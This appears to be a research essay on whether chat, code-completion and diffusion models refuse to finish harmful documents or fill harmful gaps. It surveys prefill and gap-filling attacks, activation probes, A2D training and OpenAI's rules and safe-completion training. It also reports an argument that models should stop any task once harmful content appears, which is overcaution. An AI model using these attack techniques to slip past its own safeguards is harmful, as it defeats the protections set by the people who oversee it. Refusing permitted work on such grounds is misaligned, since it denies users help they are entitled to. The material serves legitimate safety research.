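*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) shows that a model can comply after a prefill while still representing the request as harmful. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100% of a set of harmful requests without a prefill, but only 3% when its response was prefilled with a short, agreeable opening. A probe reading the model's activations at the end of the prompt gave an average harm score of 0.98 to requests the model complied with, 0.97 to those it refused, and 0.06 to harmless ones.

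Part of this result follows from the fact that such models process text from left to right, so words at the start of the reply can't change activations already computed for the prompt. As Kwon acknowledges, the harm score would have been identical with any prefill. The result is informative because the score was high, which means the model had the information it needed to refuse and continued anyway.

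The information still had some influence when the prefill was weaker. With a less committal opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with the other 29. When one refused request was paired with one that was answered, the probe scored the refused one higher 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance. With only 70 requests this is modest evidence, but it suggests that a strong prefill overrides a signal that would otherwise affect whether the model refuses.

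Kwon next tested where in the reply refusal could be restored. Kwon measured how the model's activations early in a reply differ between refusing and complying, then added that difference to replies with a prefill. This brought refusal back to 74% on requests not used to calculate the difference. A random change of the same size had no effect, and refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. Changing the first half of the reply worked about as well as changing all of it, while changing only the opening token restored 13%. In a related experiment, adding a signal for harm instead had almost no effect in the second half of the reply, even at double strength.

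The decisive period is longer than a single token but still short. The replies in these experiments ran for 18 tokens after the prefill, so "the first half" means the prefill and roughly the next seven to nine tokens. This finding agrees with shallow alignment and adds a causal test of it.

### Testing a base model

A prefill might influence the model so strongly because it suppresses a safety mechanism added in post-training. Or the model might just be predicting text that fits the preceding words, and a refusal would not fit. Kwon distinguished between these explanations by cutting a connection and checking whether it mattered in a model with no safety training.

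The connection was the attention that the early tokens of the reply pay to the prefill. With it cut, the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 24% of the time instead of 3%. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other tokens in the prompt, and refusals stayed at about 1%. A base model doesn't refuse in this test, so the comparison between models uses the share of replies with harmful content:

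| Model | No change | Attention to the prefill cut | Same amount cut elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

Cutting the connection reduced harmful content at least as much in the base models as in the chat model. Base models have no safety mechanism to recover, which suggests that the prefill does not work by disabling one. The model continues the harmful text because that text is already in its context. Post-training mainly affects what a model does when the text has less influence on it. The chat model then sometimes refuses, while the base model drifts to other content.

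Post-training itself adds a small tendency to refuse. Cutting the connection makes the compliant words less likely. In the chat model, words that begin a refusal gained 24% as much probability as the compliant words lost, compared with 3% in the base model.

The main doubt about this control is whether the base models were free of safety training. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that pretrained Qwen models already refuse some harmful requests, and suspect that these models had some alignment training. Repeating the control with a base model whose training data predates chat assistants would be more convincing. Still, the Qwen base models produced harmful content about two-thirds of the time, so any safety mechanism in them was weak. It is hard to see how disabling it could explain drops of almost 40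 points.

### How much of a contest is it?

Deng and colleagues describe a conflict between a drive to continue and a learned defence. Kwon's results suggest the conflict is rather one-sided. The whole model continues by default, and refusing is a learned exception that has to take hold early in the reply.

The two studies' results on individual heads also seem to conflict, but both fit a model in which many components contribute to refusal and none is essential. Kwon removed each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, and refusal never fell. Deng and colleagues found that removing a single safety head from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat raised the attack success rate on AdvBench from 16% to 21%. The studies used different models and different conditions. Kwon's test appears to have used plain requests, which the model refused every time, so other heads could make up for a missing one. Deng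 and colleagues tested under a prefill, where refusal was less secure and a small loss could be enough to make the model comply.

Orgad and colleagues complicate the idea that harmful continuation is just ordinary prediction. They searched for weights, the numbers a model learns in training, that matter for writing harmful answers but not for harmless tasks. In models with 8 to 32 billion weights, setting 0.0005% to 0.001% of them to zero (about 40,000 to 80,000 in the smallest model) sharply reduced harmful answers. The altered models went back to refusing even after a prefill. When the team also disabled refusal, the models often produced incoherent text instead of harmful instructions, though they could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger.

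Removing so few weights affected harmful text selectively, which suggests that writing it doesn't use exactly the same machinery as writing anything else. The separation was much clearer in aligned models than in their pretrained counterparts, so post-training seems to reorganise how a model produces harmful text as well as teaching it to refuse. This is compatible with Kwon's finding, because a reply may follow a prefill for ordinary reasons and still need particular weights to produce its harmful content. The effect wasn't perfectly selective, since the altered models also followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions about money.

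### From the start of a reply to a document in a message

The models in these experiments are small and mostly old compared with current assistants. Kwon ran most tests on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. The prefill worked less well on the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, which still refused 24% of the time. Cutting that model's attention to the prefill reduced harmful content but didn't increase refusals. At 14 billion weights, a heavily safety-trained model still went from refusing every request to refusing 15%. It is unknown whether the largest models have the same components, and outside researchers can't inspect the ones that companies keep closed.

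Short outputs are a particular problem for the work on attention heads, where Deng and colleagues stopped every reply after 32 tokens, perhaps two dozen words. That is long enough to see whether a model starts to comply, but not whether it provides anything useful. The cutoff could also hide the late refusals that Kim, Park and Choi observed, because a reply that refuses after one long sentence would look compliant.

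The biggest difference from a completion request is the position of the invitation to continue. Deng and colleagues' clean prompt contains the same invitation in the user's message, and their models usually refused it. This is evidence against assuming that unfinished text affects a model equally wherever it appears. But their invitation is only a short phrase added to an openly harmful request, while a completion request may contain pages of text and an innocent-looking instruction.

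Unlike a prefill, a document in the user's message can also change how the model reads the request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that activations at the last token of the user's instruction mostly reflect whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the chat-template tokens that follow mostly reflect whether the model will refuse. Removing the template tokens made the models refuse much less, which may help explain why other studies found models less safe without a template. A completion request leaves these tokens in place, so the model still reaches the point where a refusal normally forms, and it has read the whole document by then.

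Something about the prompt must then weaken one of the two signals. *HARC* (2026) reports that prompts written to get past safeguards do this before the model produces any text, and that different types of attack weaken different signals. It is not yet known which signal a half-written document weakens. In HarDBench, Kim and colleagues measured only the models' behaviour, and their results could support either answer. GPT-4o's willingness to edit drafts it had classed as dangerous suggests a weaker refusal signal, while the moderation filters' misses suggest a weaker harmfulness signal. Kwon's probe had similar trouble with unfamiliar phrasing, averaging 0.97 for harmful requests like those it was trained on but only 0.49 for those worded differently.

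The results about prefills become more relevant once the model has begun its reply. If its first word in answer to the bread request is "rise", the next tokens can attend to that word as they would to a prefill. The short early window that Kwon found probably applies then, and the delay until the end of a sentence might too. The reply can also attend to the user's document, which adds a second source of influence. Researchers could measure how much this matters by cutting the attention from the early reply to the document, as Kwon did for the prefill.

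Researchers could also measure both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal in the open models from HarDBench, for the direct request, the bare draft and the draft with its editing instruction. If the editing instruction lowers only the refusal signal, a monitor that reads the model's activations could still catch the request. If the draft lowers the harmfulness signal too, the monitor would miss many of the requests that the model fails to refuse.

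## Is filling in blanks different from continuing where a text stops?

For an ordinary chat assistant, filling in blanks differs from continuing a text mainly in what text the model is given and how much it has to write. The document is in the user's message either way, so the model can still refuse at the start of its reply. The difference is much larger for models that fill gaps directly, because their output can start in the middle of a document, where a refusal doesn't obviously fit.

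### Text on both sides of a gap

Suppose the bread recipe is missing some quantities and times: "Mix 500 g of flour with [amount] of water, [amount] of salt and 2 g of dried yeast. Knead for [time]. Cover the dough and leave it for [time]. In the morning, shape it and bake it at 230 °C for [time]."

The text after a gap rules out answers that the text before it would allow. A model given only the text up to "leave it for" might well predict "two hours", but the next sentence begins "In the morning", so the answer has to be something like "overnight". The answer also has to fit the words that follow it, which limits its length and grammatical form.

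The answers might be 350 g, 10 g, ten minutes, overnight and 35 minutes. Someone who saw only that list couldn't tell whether it was for bread or papier-mâché.

In *Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks*, Donahue, Lee and Liang (2020) trained GPT-2 to produce lists of this kind. The model reads the whole template and a separator, then writes the missing pieces in order. Because the entire template comes before the answers, even a left-to-right model can use the text on both sides of every gap. Donahue and colleagues measured the benefit using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between. For missing sentences in short stories, perplexity was 18.3 when the model saw only the preceding text, 27.1 when it saw only the following text and 15.6 when it saw both.

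Continuing a text is a special case of filling in a blank, in which nothing follows the gap. *The Case for a Single Model that can Both Generate Continuations* (2022) argues from this that developers should train models to fill gaps first and then check that they can also continue text.

The main safety consequence is that a harmful answer can look benign outside the template, so a judge or filter has to check the two together.

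### What a chat assistant does with a template

A chat assistant receives "[amount]" as ordinary text in the user's message, and nothing forces the model to fill in the blank. Its reply could begin with "350", with "Here" or with a refusal.

The risk may depend on whether the model lists only the missing items or rewrites the whole document. If it lists the items, its first token is already part of an answer, and once it has started the list it will probably continue. If it rewrites the document, it copies text such as "Mix 500 g of flour with" before it reaches the first gap. With a harmful document, the reply would then contain harmful text before the model had added anything, and it would be past the opening, where safety training has the most effect. Nobody seems to have tested which layout is riskier.

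A strict format can also make models less likely to refuse. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) reports that models refuse less when a multiple-choice question offers only unsafe answers and no way to decline. Letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering helped only partly. A template with blanks for an amount, a time and a temperature also has no slot for "I won't help with this". But its blanks are open-ended, and the model can write something else unless the user demands a bare list. The multiple-choice result therefore suggests that templates carry a risk, but it doesn't show how large that risk is.

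A chat model could produce fewer harmful answers to blanks than to open endings just because it is worse at filling blanks. Instruction tuning seems to make models worse at this, at least in code. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026), the instruction-tuned version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder scored 55 on a gap-filling test, while its base version scored 73. On a test of ordinary completion, the tuned version scored 64 and the base version scored 36. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (2025) found a larger loss in gap-filling for DeepSeek-Coder, from 84.6% to 39.4%, when the chat version received the task as a prompt.

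Current models fill gaps in prose reasonably well. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) removed one to three consecutive sentences from stories, news articles and encyclopedia entries and had models restore them. The average quality score was 3.80 out of 5, and the best model scored 4.02.

### The missing comparison

There is almost no controlled evidence on whether chat models are more willing to fill in blanks than to continue a text that stops partway. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given them the same harmful documents in both forms. None of the nine tasks that Chu and colleagues tested involved filling in blanks.

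*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) used twelve tasks and also left out filling in blanks. Its results show how much the task can matter. Llama 3.1 8B refused 56 harmful prompts that asked it to continue a passage, but none that asked it to label each word's part of speech. Tasks with a short, fixed output do not always draw few refusals, since picking out keywords drew 61, though from a larger set of prompts. Filling in blanks has a short output, like labelling, but adds new content, like continuation, so these figures don't show which it would resemble.

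The nearest test is two years old and covers only code. For *RMCBench*, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) collected malicious programs, removed a function or a few lines from each, marked the gap and added a comment describing what the missing part should do. The gaps averaged 3.8 lines. Eleven chat models refused an average of 15% of these completion requests, compared with 61% of direct requests that named the malicious purpose and 28% of those that described the same sort of program without naming that purpose. They refused only 7% of requests to translate a complete malicious program into another programming language.

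The 15% refusal rate combines two kinds of prompt. Eighty had a marked gap, and twenty gave only the start of a function and left the rest open. Chen and colleagues don't report the two separately, but each model answered each prompt once, so the published totals limit what the two rates could be. If as many of each model's refusals as possible were on open-ended prompts, the models refused 5% of the gaps and 57% of the open endings. If all the refusals were on gaps, the models refused 19% of the gaps and none of the open endings. Either way, they refused gaps less often than direct requests. But gaps could be much riskier than open endings or somewhat safer.

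Chen and colleagues told their judge to count any completed gap as harmful, even if the new code was harmless on its own, because it completed a malicious program. This rule is sensible for blanks, but it counts a wrong or trivial answer the same as a working one.

Researchers could easily build a fair test by removing one passage from the middle of each document, then showing a model either the text on both sides of the gap or only the text before it. The missing passage would be the same in both versions, so any difference in refusals would come from the form of the request. They would also need harmless documents to measure how well each model fills gaps in general.

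### Models that write straight into the gap

Some models don't need to answer a user's message to fill a gap. When a programmer pauses in the middle of a file, an autocomplete tool has to supply code that fits both what is above the cursor and what is below it. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, taught left-to-right models to do this by rearranging their training data. They cut a document into three parts at random, moved the middle to the end and put a special marker before each part:

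beginning, ending, middle

The model still predicts one token after another, but it receives the ending before it writes the middle. To fill a gap, the tool supplies the beginning, the ending and a marker for the middle. The model then writes until it produces an end token, which signals that the new text has joined up with the ending. Bavarian and colleagues rearranged about half the training documents in this order for models of up to 6.9 billion weights and found no loss in ordinary continuation.

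This format has no user turn or reply. The output goes straight into the file, so a refusal would cause a syntax error unless the model wrote it as a comment. These tools also usually run base models, because a chat template interferes with the gap-filling markers.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Completion to Editing*, used a set of attacks on code-completion tools to compare models that fill gaps directly with chat models. The base versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-V3, which filled the gaps directly, had attack success rates of 95% to 100%. The chat versions, which replied with an edit that quoted the lines to change and then gave the replacement, had rates of 5.5% to 20%. However, the two groups differed in both training and output format. The base models would probably have been easy to attack in any format, so the result mostly shows the effect of using a model without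 safety training.

### How masked diffusion works

Masked diffusion models are a better test, because developers have trained some of them as chat assistants and they still fill gaps directly. Such a model starts with a row of hidden positions and fills them in over several steps, in any order rather than from left to right. The best-known open example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large Language Diffusion Models*.

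In training, the developers take a text x₀ and pick a number t at random between 0 and 1. They replace each token with a mask symbol with probability t, which gives a partly hidden text xₜ, and the model predicts all the hidden tokens at once. The loss it learns to reduce is

L = −E[ (1/t) × Σᵢ 1(token i is masked) × log p(x₀ⁱ | xₜ) ]

E is the average over texts and random masks, and x₀ⁱ is the original token at position i. The term 1(…) equals 1 for masked positions and 0 for the rest, so the model is scored only on the masked tokens. A small t masks few tokens, and dividing by t compensates for this. If t is 0.5 and the model assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 to the correct tokens at the two masked positions, that text contributes 2 × (0.22 + 0.69), or about 1.8.

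To turn LLaDA into an assistant, Nie and colleagues continued this training on 4.5 million prompt-response pairs, masking only the response. The user's words therefore stay visible and fixed. Short responses end in a run of end tokens, so the model also learns to fill unused space with them.

When LLaDA answers a question, it starts with a fixed number of masked tokens. At each step it predicts all of them, keeps the highest-confidence predictions and masks the rest again. Going from time t to an earlier time s, it masks a fraction s/t of the new predictions. For a 12-token reply in four equal steps, it predicts 12 tokens and masks 9, predicts 9 and masks 6, predicts 6 and masks 3, then predicts the last 3 and keeps them.

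Anyone running the model can also fix some words of the reply in advance and mask only the gaps, much as they could prefill an ordinary model's reply. In the bread recipe, the model might fill in "overnight" at the first step, because "In the morning" makes that word so likely, and fill in the amount of water afterward.

### Where a refusal could go

A template in the reply leaves a model little room to refuse. The first words are already written, and a gap of two or three tokens is too short for a sentence. A refusal in the gap, as in "Mix 500 g of flour with I'm sorry of water", would be unlikely given the training data. Researchers have shown that aligned diffusion models fill harmful blanks at high rates.

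When LLaDA and Dream, a similar model, are free to write the whole reply, they still put refusals at the front, as left-to-right models do. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that refusal words appeared mostly in the first 8% of steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions.

A refusal placed later in the reply still has some effect, because each position can influence the positions before and after it. Wang and colleagues fixed a short refusal at various points in the reply of LLaDA's base version before the model wrote anything else. The attack success rate was 86% without the refusal, 8% with it at the start and 42% with it three-quarters of the way through. Some of the drop may come from the judge, which would also have read the inserted refusal.

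They also found that 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers showed signs of a refusal at some point during generation, but only 4% kept a refusal word. In most cases, other predictions replaced the refusal before it became fixed.

All this concerns gaps in the reply. Released diffusion models do badly at filling masks in the user's message. In *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026) had LLaDA and Dream fill a masked stretch at the start of a prompt. In one published example, LLaDA put end tokens in every position. Adding the filled-in text lowered Dream's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 79% to 54%. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi attribute this to chat training that masks only responses, and further training that also masked prompts largely fixed it. A user who types "[amount]" into a diffusion chatbot is therefore still making an ordinary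 completion request, which the model answers in its reply.

### A2D: refusing inside the gap

If a refusal doesn't fit in a blank, a developer can train the model to fill the blank with something that does. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains models to output the end token, which fits in a single position and already serves as padding in diffusion models.

Their method changes normal training only for harmful responses. As usual, they mask a random share of a response's tokens and train the model to predict them. The correct answers for a safe response are the original tokens, but for a harmful one, the correct answer at every masked position is the end token. If bread recipes were forbidden, the model would learn to put end tokens in place of "350", "overnight" and even "the". Because the number of masked tokens varies from almost none to all of them, the model learns to refuse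 both before it has written anything and when only one gap remains.

This works well for answers that look harmless out of context, such as "230 °C". The model learns that nothing should go in that gap given the surrounding text, so it doesn't have to treat the temperature itself as dangerous.

Jeung and colleagues used 30,000 examples to apply A2D to three diffusion models that already had chat training. Then, for 160 standard harmful requests, they fixed pieces of harmful text in place in the models' replies, with masked gaps in between. The table shows the attack success rate alongside results for two methods that are more common, training the model to write refusals and training it to prefer safe responses over harmful ones.

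| Model | Before | Refusal training | Preference training | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 82.9% | 79.6% | 45.0% | 1.3% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 82.7% | 80.6% | 72.5% | 3.5% |
| Dream | 84.4% | 85.4% | 68.1% | 0.0% |

Refusal training did almost nothing, which is expected if it teaches models to start a reply with an apology, since the template already fills in the start. A2D worked in every order of filling the gaps that the team tried, including left to right, right to left and random. In a harder test, the team left only one sentence of a harmful answer blank. A2D kept the attack's success rate near zero for all three models, while the rate on Dream stayed above 60% with every other method.

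LLaDA lost little ability. Its average score fell from 66.6 to 66.2 on general knowledge and from 41.4 to 40.6 on mathematics, and it rose slightly on coding. Using a common word as the refusal signal instead of the end token also blocked most attacks, but it lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by more than seven points.

However, a model may produce end tokens because it refuses or because it can't fill the gap, and a judge of harmful content scores both as safe. Even before A2D training, two other kinds of attack almost never succeeded against Dream when it wrote from right to left. Jeung and colleagues explain that Dream was mostly producing end tokens because it writes poorly in that direction.

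It is also unclear how well A2D models fill harmless blanks in alarming documents, such as a chemistry worksheet or a safety manual, because the tests for excessive refusal used ordinary prompts. All three models answered every harmless question in a set written to sound dangerous. On 70 long, harmless prompts, LLaDA answered 33 after A2D training, down from 39, while LLaDA-1.5 answered 38, up from 32. These small changes could be due to chance.

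A more relevant test for completion requests used harmful requests rewritten as tasks such as completing code, filling in a table or continuing a text, with the material in the user's message. A2D reduced the attack success rate from 57% to 17% for LLaDA, from 58% to 22% for LLaDA-1.5 and from 42% to 9% for Dream. These are large improvements, but the models still gave harmful answers far more often than in the tests with gaps in the reply. The rewriting also disguised the requests' purpose, which may explain why A2D worked less well.

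## When should a model decline to finish a document?

Training a model to leave harmful blanks empty only helps if someone has decided which blanks are harmful. A reasonable rule is that a model may work on the text a user supplies but shouldn't add a missing part that makes the document more dangerous. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains roughly this rule. The rule works well for a procedure with missing quantities, where the gap is a fact the user may not know. Manifestos and threatening letters are harder, because the user may already know everything that belongs in the gap.

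### The case for helping

The main argument for helping is that the user already has the text. OpenAI uses this argument to justify translating, summarising and correcting harmful text. It reasons that a new version adds little risk if the user has the old one, and that people can do much of this work with simpler tools.

Many people have ordinary reasons to complete ugly documents. A novelist may need the last page of a fanatic's manifesto, and a content moderator may want varied abusive letters to test a filter. A historian might want suggestions for the missing lines of a torn propaganda leaflet. Refusing these people denies them useful help, and it prevents little harm if nearly everyone who asks has similar reasons. But their reasons don't all justify the same help. A novelist needs the manifesto to sound convincing but doesn't need working instructions for a bomb that appears in the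 story.

Both arguments concern parts of one calculation:

expected added harm = p × u × H

Here p is the probability that the user will misuse the finished document, u is how much finishing it raises the chance that the misuse succeeds, and H is the harm if it succeeds. The probability p is small if most people who ask have ordinary reasons, and u is small if the user already has the text, but neither condition limits H.

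As an invented example, suppose one in 1,000 requests to finish a dangerous procedure comes from someone who would use it, the model's help raises their chance of success by 20 percentage points, and success would kill ten people. That is one extra death for every 500 requests. Now suppose one in five requests to finish a threatening letter comes from someone who would send it, and the model's help raises the chance of frightening the recipient by five percentage points. That is one extra frightened person for every 100 requests. Finishing the procedure is clearly worse, even though misuse is 200 times as likely with the letter.

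### The case for declining

A request to finish a document asks for something that isn't in the user's text, which is the most basic objection to the argument that the user already has the harmful content. The user may know the missing part and only want help with the wording, but a model usually can't determine whether that's the case.

A document can also be strong evidence of what the user intends. A threatening letter with a realistic name, a home address and tomorrow's date looks like something the user means to send. Under the Model Spec, a model should refuse to help users who indicate illicit intent, even if it would give the same information in another context, because helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

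A pasted document shows its author's intent, which may differ from the user's, because the author could be a character in a novel or a stranger who wrote to the user. The Spec forbids models from deciding whether to refuse by asking users about their intent, presumably because users could lie about being novelists. When the user's intent is unclear and no other rule applies, the model should normally assume the user means well and help.

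Chu and colleagues base their case for declining on professional ethics. They say the code of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as a text on weapon production, even though translation itself is morally neutral. They also cite Mehanna's conviction for providing material support to al-Qaeda, which included translating extremist books and videos into English. They conclude that a model should stop work on any task, however innocent, when it finds harmful content in the user's material.

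Chu and colleagues use a much stricter standard than OpenAI's. They count every harmful translation in their tests as a failure, but many of those translations would be acceptable under OpenAI's Model Spec.

The comparison with translators has limits. A human translator can ask who the client is and what the text is for, and a client they refuse can find another translator. A model often has only the text and an instruction, and a strict rule would make it refuse every moderator and historian who uses it.

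OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, state that the company's rules don't replace the legal, professional and ethical obligations that should influence how people use AI. On that view, translators whose professional code forbids a job are still bound by that code if they give the text to ChatGPT.

Someone who thinks Chu and colleagues go too far on translation could still accept their reasoning for completion requests. If a translator who adds nothing may have to refuse, a writer asked to supply the missing part has a stronger reason to refuse.

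### Three unfinished documents

A user might ask a model to complete a dangerous procedure that has every step written out but no quantities, like a bread recipe without measurements. The quantities could be most of what makes the procedure useful, and the people near whoever carried it out would suffer the harm. The argument that the user already has the information is weakest here, because having the steps doesn't show that the user knows the quantities, and the blanks suggest that they don't.

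A leaflet that argues for a ban on leaf blowers might break off before telling residents what to do. Its author could probably write the ending. A model would add a call to action and perhaps better prose, but no facts the author lacks. In a violent manifesto, though, the call to action may be the worst part, because it could be the first passage that tells readers to hurt someone. Those readers could then harm the people the manifesto targets. The argument that the user already has the document leaves out these readers, who don't have it yet. That argument is more convincing for an old manifesto that anyone can find online than for the user's own draft.

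The third document is a letter to a neighbour who has kept a borrowed ladder for a year. It sets out the complaint, is missing a paragraph, and ends, "I hope it won't come to that." The missing paragraph is obviously the threat, perhaps to go to a small claims court. The writer knows the neighbour and the grievance, so a model would add no information. But if the writer wanted to threaten violence, the model would be composing the threat, and reading it could frighten the neighbour even if the writer never acted on it. Someone who stops just before the threat may also be hesitating, and a finished paragraph would make the letter easier to send.

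A different gap in the same letter might need only the date when the neighbour borrowed the ladder. Filling it would add nothing threatening, but it could still complete a threatening letter. A model that judged only the finished document would be too strict, though, because it would decline even to correct the spelling if the user's own words were bad enough.

To decide whether to finish a document, a model should compare what someone could do with the draft and with the finished version. The comparison should include earlier requests in the conversation, because someone who asks for a recipe's ten missing quantities one at a time ends up with the same recipe as someone who asks for all ten at once.

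### What developers' rules allow

The 2025 Model Spec permits limited transformations of text that the user has supplied, such as translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying and improving grammar, even if the result would otherwise break the rules on restricted or sensitive content. But the model "should not create or infer missing parts of the user's disallowed content", and it shouldn't clarify or correct instructions for harmful or illicit activities. A separate rule against helping with illicit behaviour forbids improving a user's plans. These rules prohibit most of what the editing instructions in HarDBench requested, such as clarifying terms and adding missing quantities.

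The permission applies only to text that is in the conversation, so a user can't give just the title of a banned manual and ask for a summary. There is also no exception for good causes, so a researcher and a would-be attacker should get the same answer when they ask for a missing quantity.

Applied to some typical requests, the 2025 rules seem to work like this:

| Request | Does the Spec permit it? |
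|---|---|
| Correct the grammar in a violent manifesto | Probably |
| Write the manifesto's ending | No |
| Add the missing quantities to a weapon-making procedure | No, even for research |
| Finish a gory scene in a novel | Probably |
| Finish an insulting letter | Perhaps, if the user explicitly asks for insults |
| Finish a letter that threatens violence | No, if the user means to send it |

The first answer is uncertain because the Spec also bans content that aids violent extremism. That ban appears alongside the rules on sensitive content, so the permission to transform text probably covers such content too.

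Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should avoid gratuitous abuse of individuals by default, but users can override this with an explicit instruction as long as the result breaks no other rule. The Spec's example is a professor who asks for jokes about himself, which is very different from a cruel letter to an ex-partner. If the letter attacks the recipient's race or sexual orientation, the ban on hateful content applies, and users cannot override it.

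OpenAI doesn't always let a model transform harmful text just because the user already has it. The February 2025 Model Spec banned sexual content involving minors even when the model would only be transforming text that the user had supplied, according to Mowshowitz's summary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the most serious prohibitions unchanged. The rule on missing parts has therefore probably survived in some form, though its wording may be different.

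A new passage that Mowshowitz quotes says a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email, and encourages the model to raise this where appropriate. But the model shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as the user's actual decision. For the letter about the ladder, the model could suggest waiting a day, then write a firm paragraph about the small claims court if the user still wants one.

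Mowshowitz describes the Spec as principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, emphasises character and virtue. A fixed rule against inferring missing parts is easier to predict and test, but it makes no allowance for the historian with a torn leaflet. A model that relies more on judgment could make that allowance, but it would be harder to check from outside, and a user with a convincing cover story might sway it more easily.

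### Safe-completion training

Written rules don't change a model until its developer trains it to follow them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's main recent change to this training. "Completion" in the title means the model's answer, whether or not the user supplied a document.

Refusal training teaches a model which requests to answer and which to refuse. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained this way, fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

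Safe-completion training focuses on whether the answer itself is safe. In the first stage, a model receives a prompt and the relevant safety policy, and reasons about the policy before it answers. A second model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt alone. The examples teach it to choose between answering directly, giving only general guidance, and refusing with an explanation and alternatives.

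The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score for each answer is

r = h × s

The safety score s runs from 0 for a serious violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, with minor violations in between. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1, and an answer can score well by doing what the user asked or by refusing with a good explanation and useful alternatives. A dangerous answer gets an overall score of 0 however helpful it is, and a curt refusal scores low even though it is safe.

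OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour to fit the method. The earlier policy depended mostly on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing. The new one depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, for example by giving steps, troubleshooting or ideas. Intent still matters when a user clearly states a plan to hurt people, in which case the model should refuse to give even general information.

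### Did the method work?

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They first compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained with the new method gave safer answers to dual-use prompts, which could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. On openly malicious prompts, it was about as safe as the other version, but its safe answers were much more helpful. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

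Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| | Smaller model, refusal training | Smaller model, safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| More helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 43% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 15% of GPT-5 Thinking's. When a user has a half-written procedure, the severity of unsafe answers could matter as much as their frequency, since a vague unsafe answer is less useful than an exact one.

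OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and a language model graded most of the answers. The results separate prompts by intent and type of harm, but not by whether the user supplied a document. Still, the method should suit completion requests better than refusal training does, because a harmless-looking instruction such as "finish this" doesn't make a dangerous answer any safer. The graders also get both the prompt and the answer, so they could check what the model had added, which HarDBench's judge couldn't do.

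### Finishing only part of a document

Suppose bread recipes were dangerous and a user asked a model to finish the recipe with no quantities. Some possible replies might score as follows, again with invented numbers:

| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in every quantity | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Declines in one sentence | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Declines, explains why and suggests alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
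| Tidies the safe parts and openly leaves the quantities blank | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Gives rough quantities | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

With these numbers, training would slightly favour giving rough quantities. Multiplying the two scores prevents a clearly dangerous answer from scoring well, however helpful it is, but a model can still raise its score by giving up a little safety for a lot of helpfulness. To prevent this, the grader would have to score rough quantities below about 0.67 for safety, since 0.9 × 0.67 is about 0.6. What training favours therefore depends heavily on how strictly the grader scores partial answers.

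Leaving gaps is the most natural response to a request to finish a procedure. When GPT-5 received the neutrally worded firework request, it declined to give the numbers and offered a template with symbols in their place, which a professional could fill in from the manufacturer's data. But a gap can itself reveal information. If a user's bread recipe never mentions salt, adding "[amount] of salt" reveals that bread needs it. A model should therefore leave the user's blanks as they are and avoid adding new ones that reveal a missing ingredient or step.

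Continuing only the safe parts has a similar problem. A set of well-ordered steps with one number missing may be much easier to use than the user's rough notes, even if every added sentence is harmless alone. Writing such steps could count as lowering the barrier to harm under OpenAI's policy. With the most dangerous procedures, the model would do better to stop working on the document and discuss something else, such as why the material is hazardous or which regulations apply.

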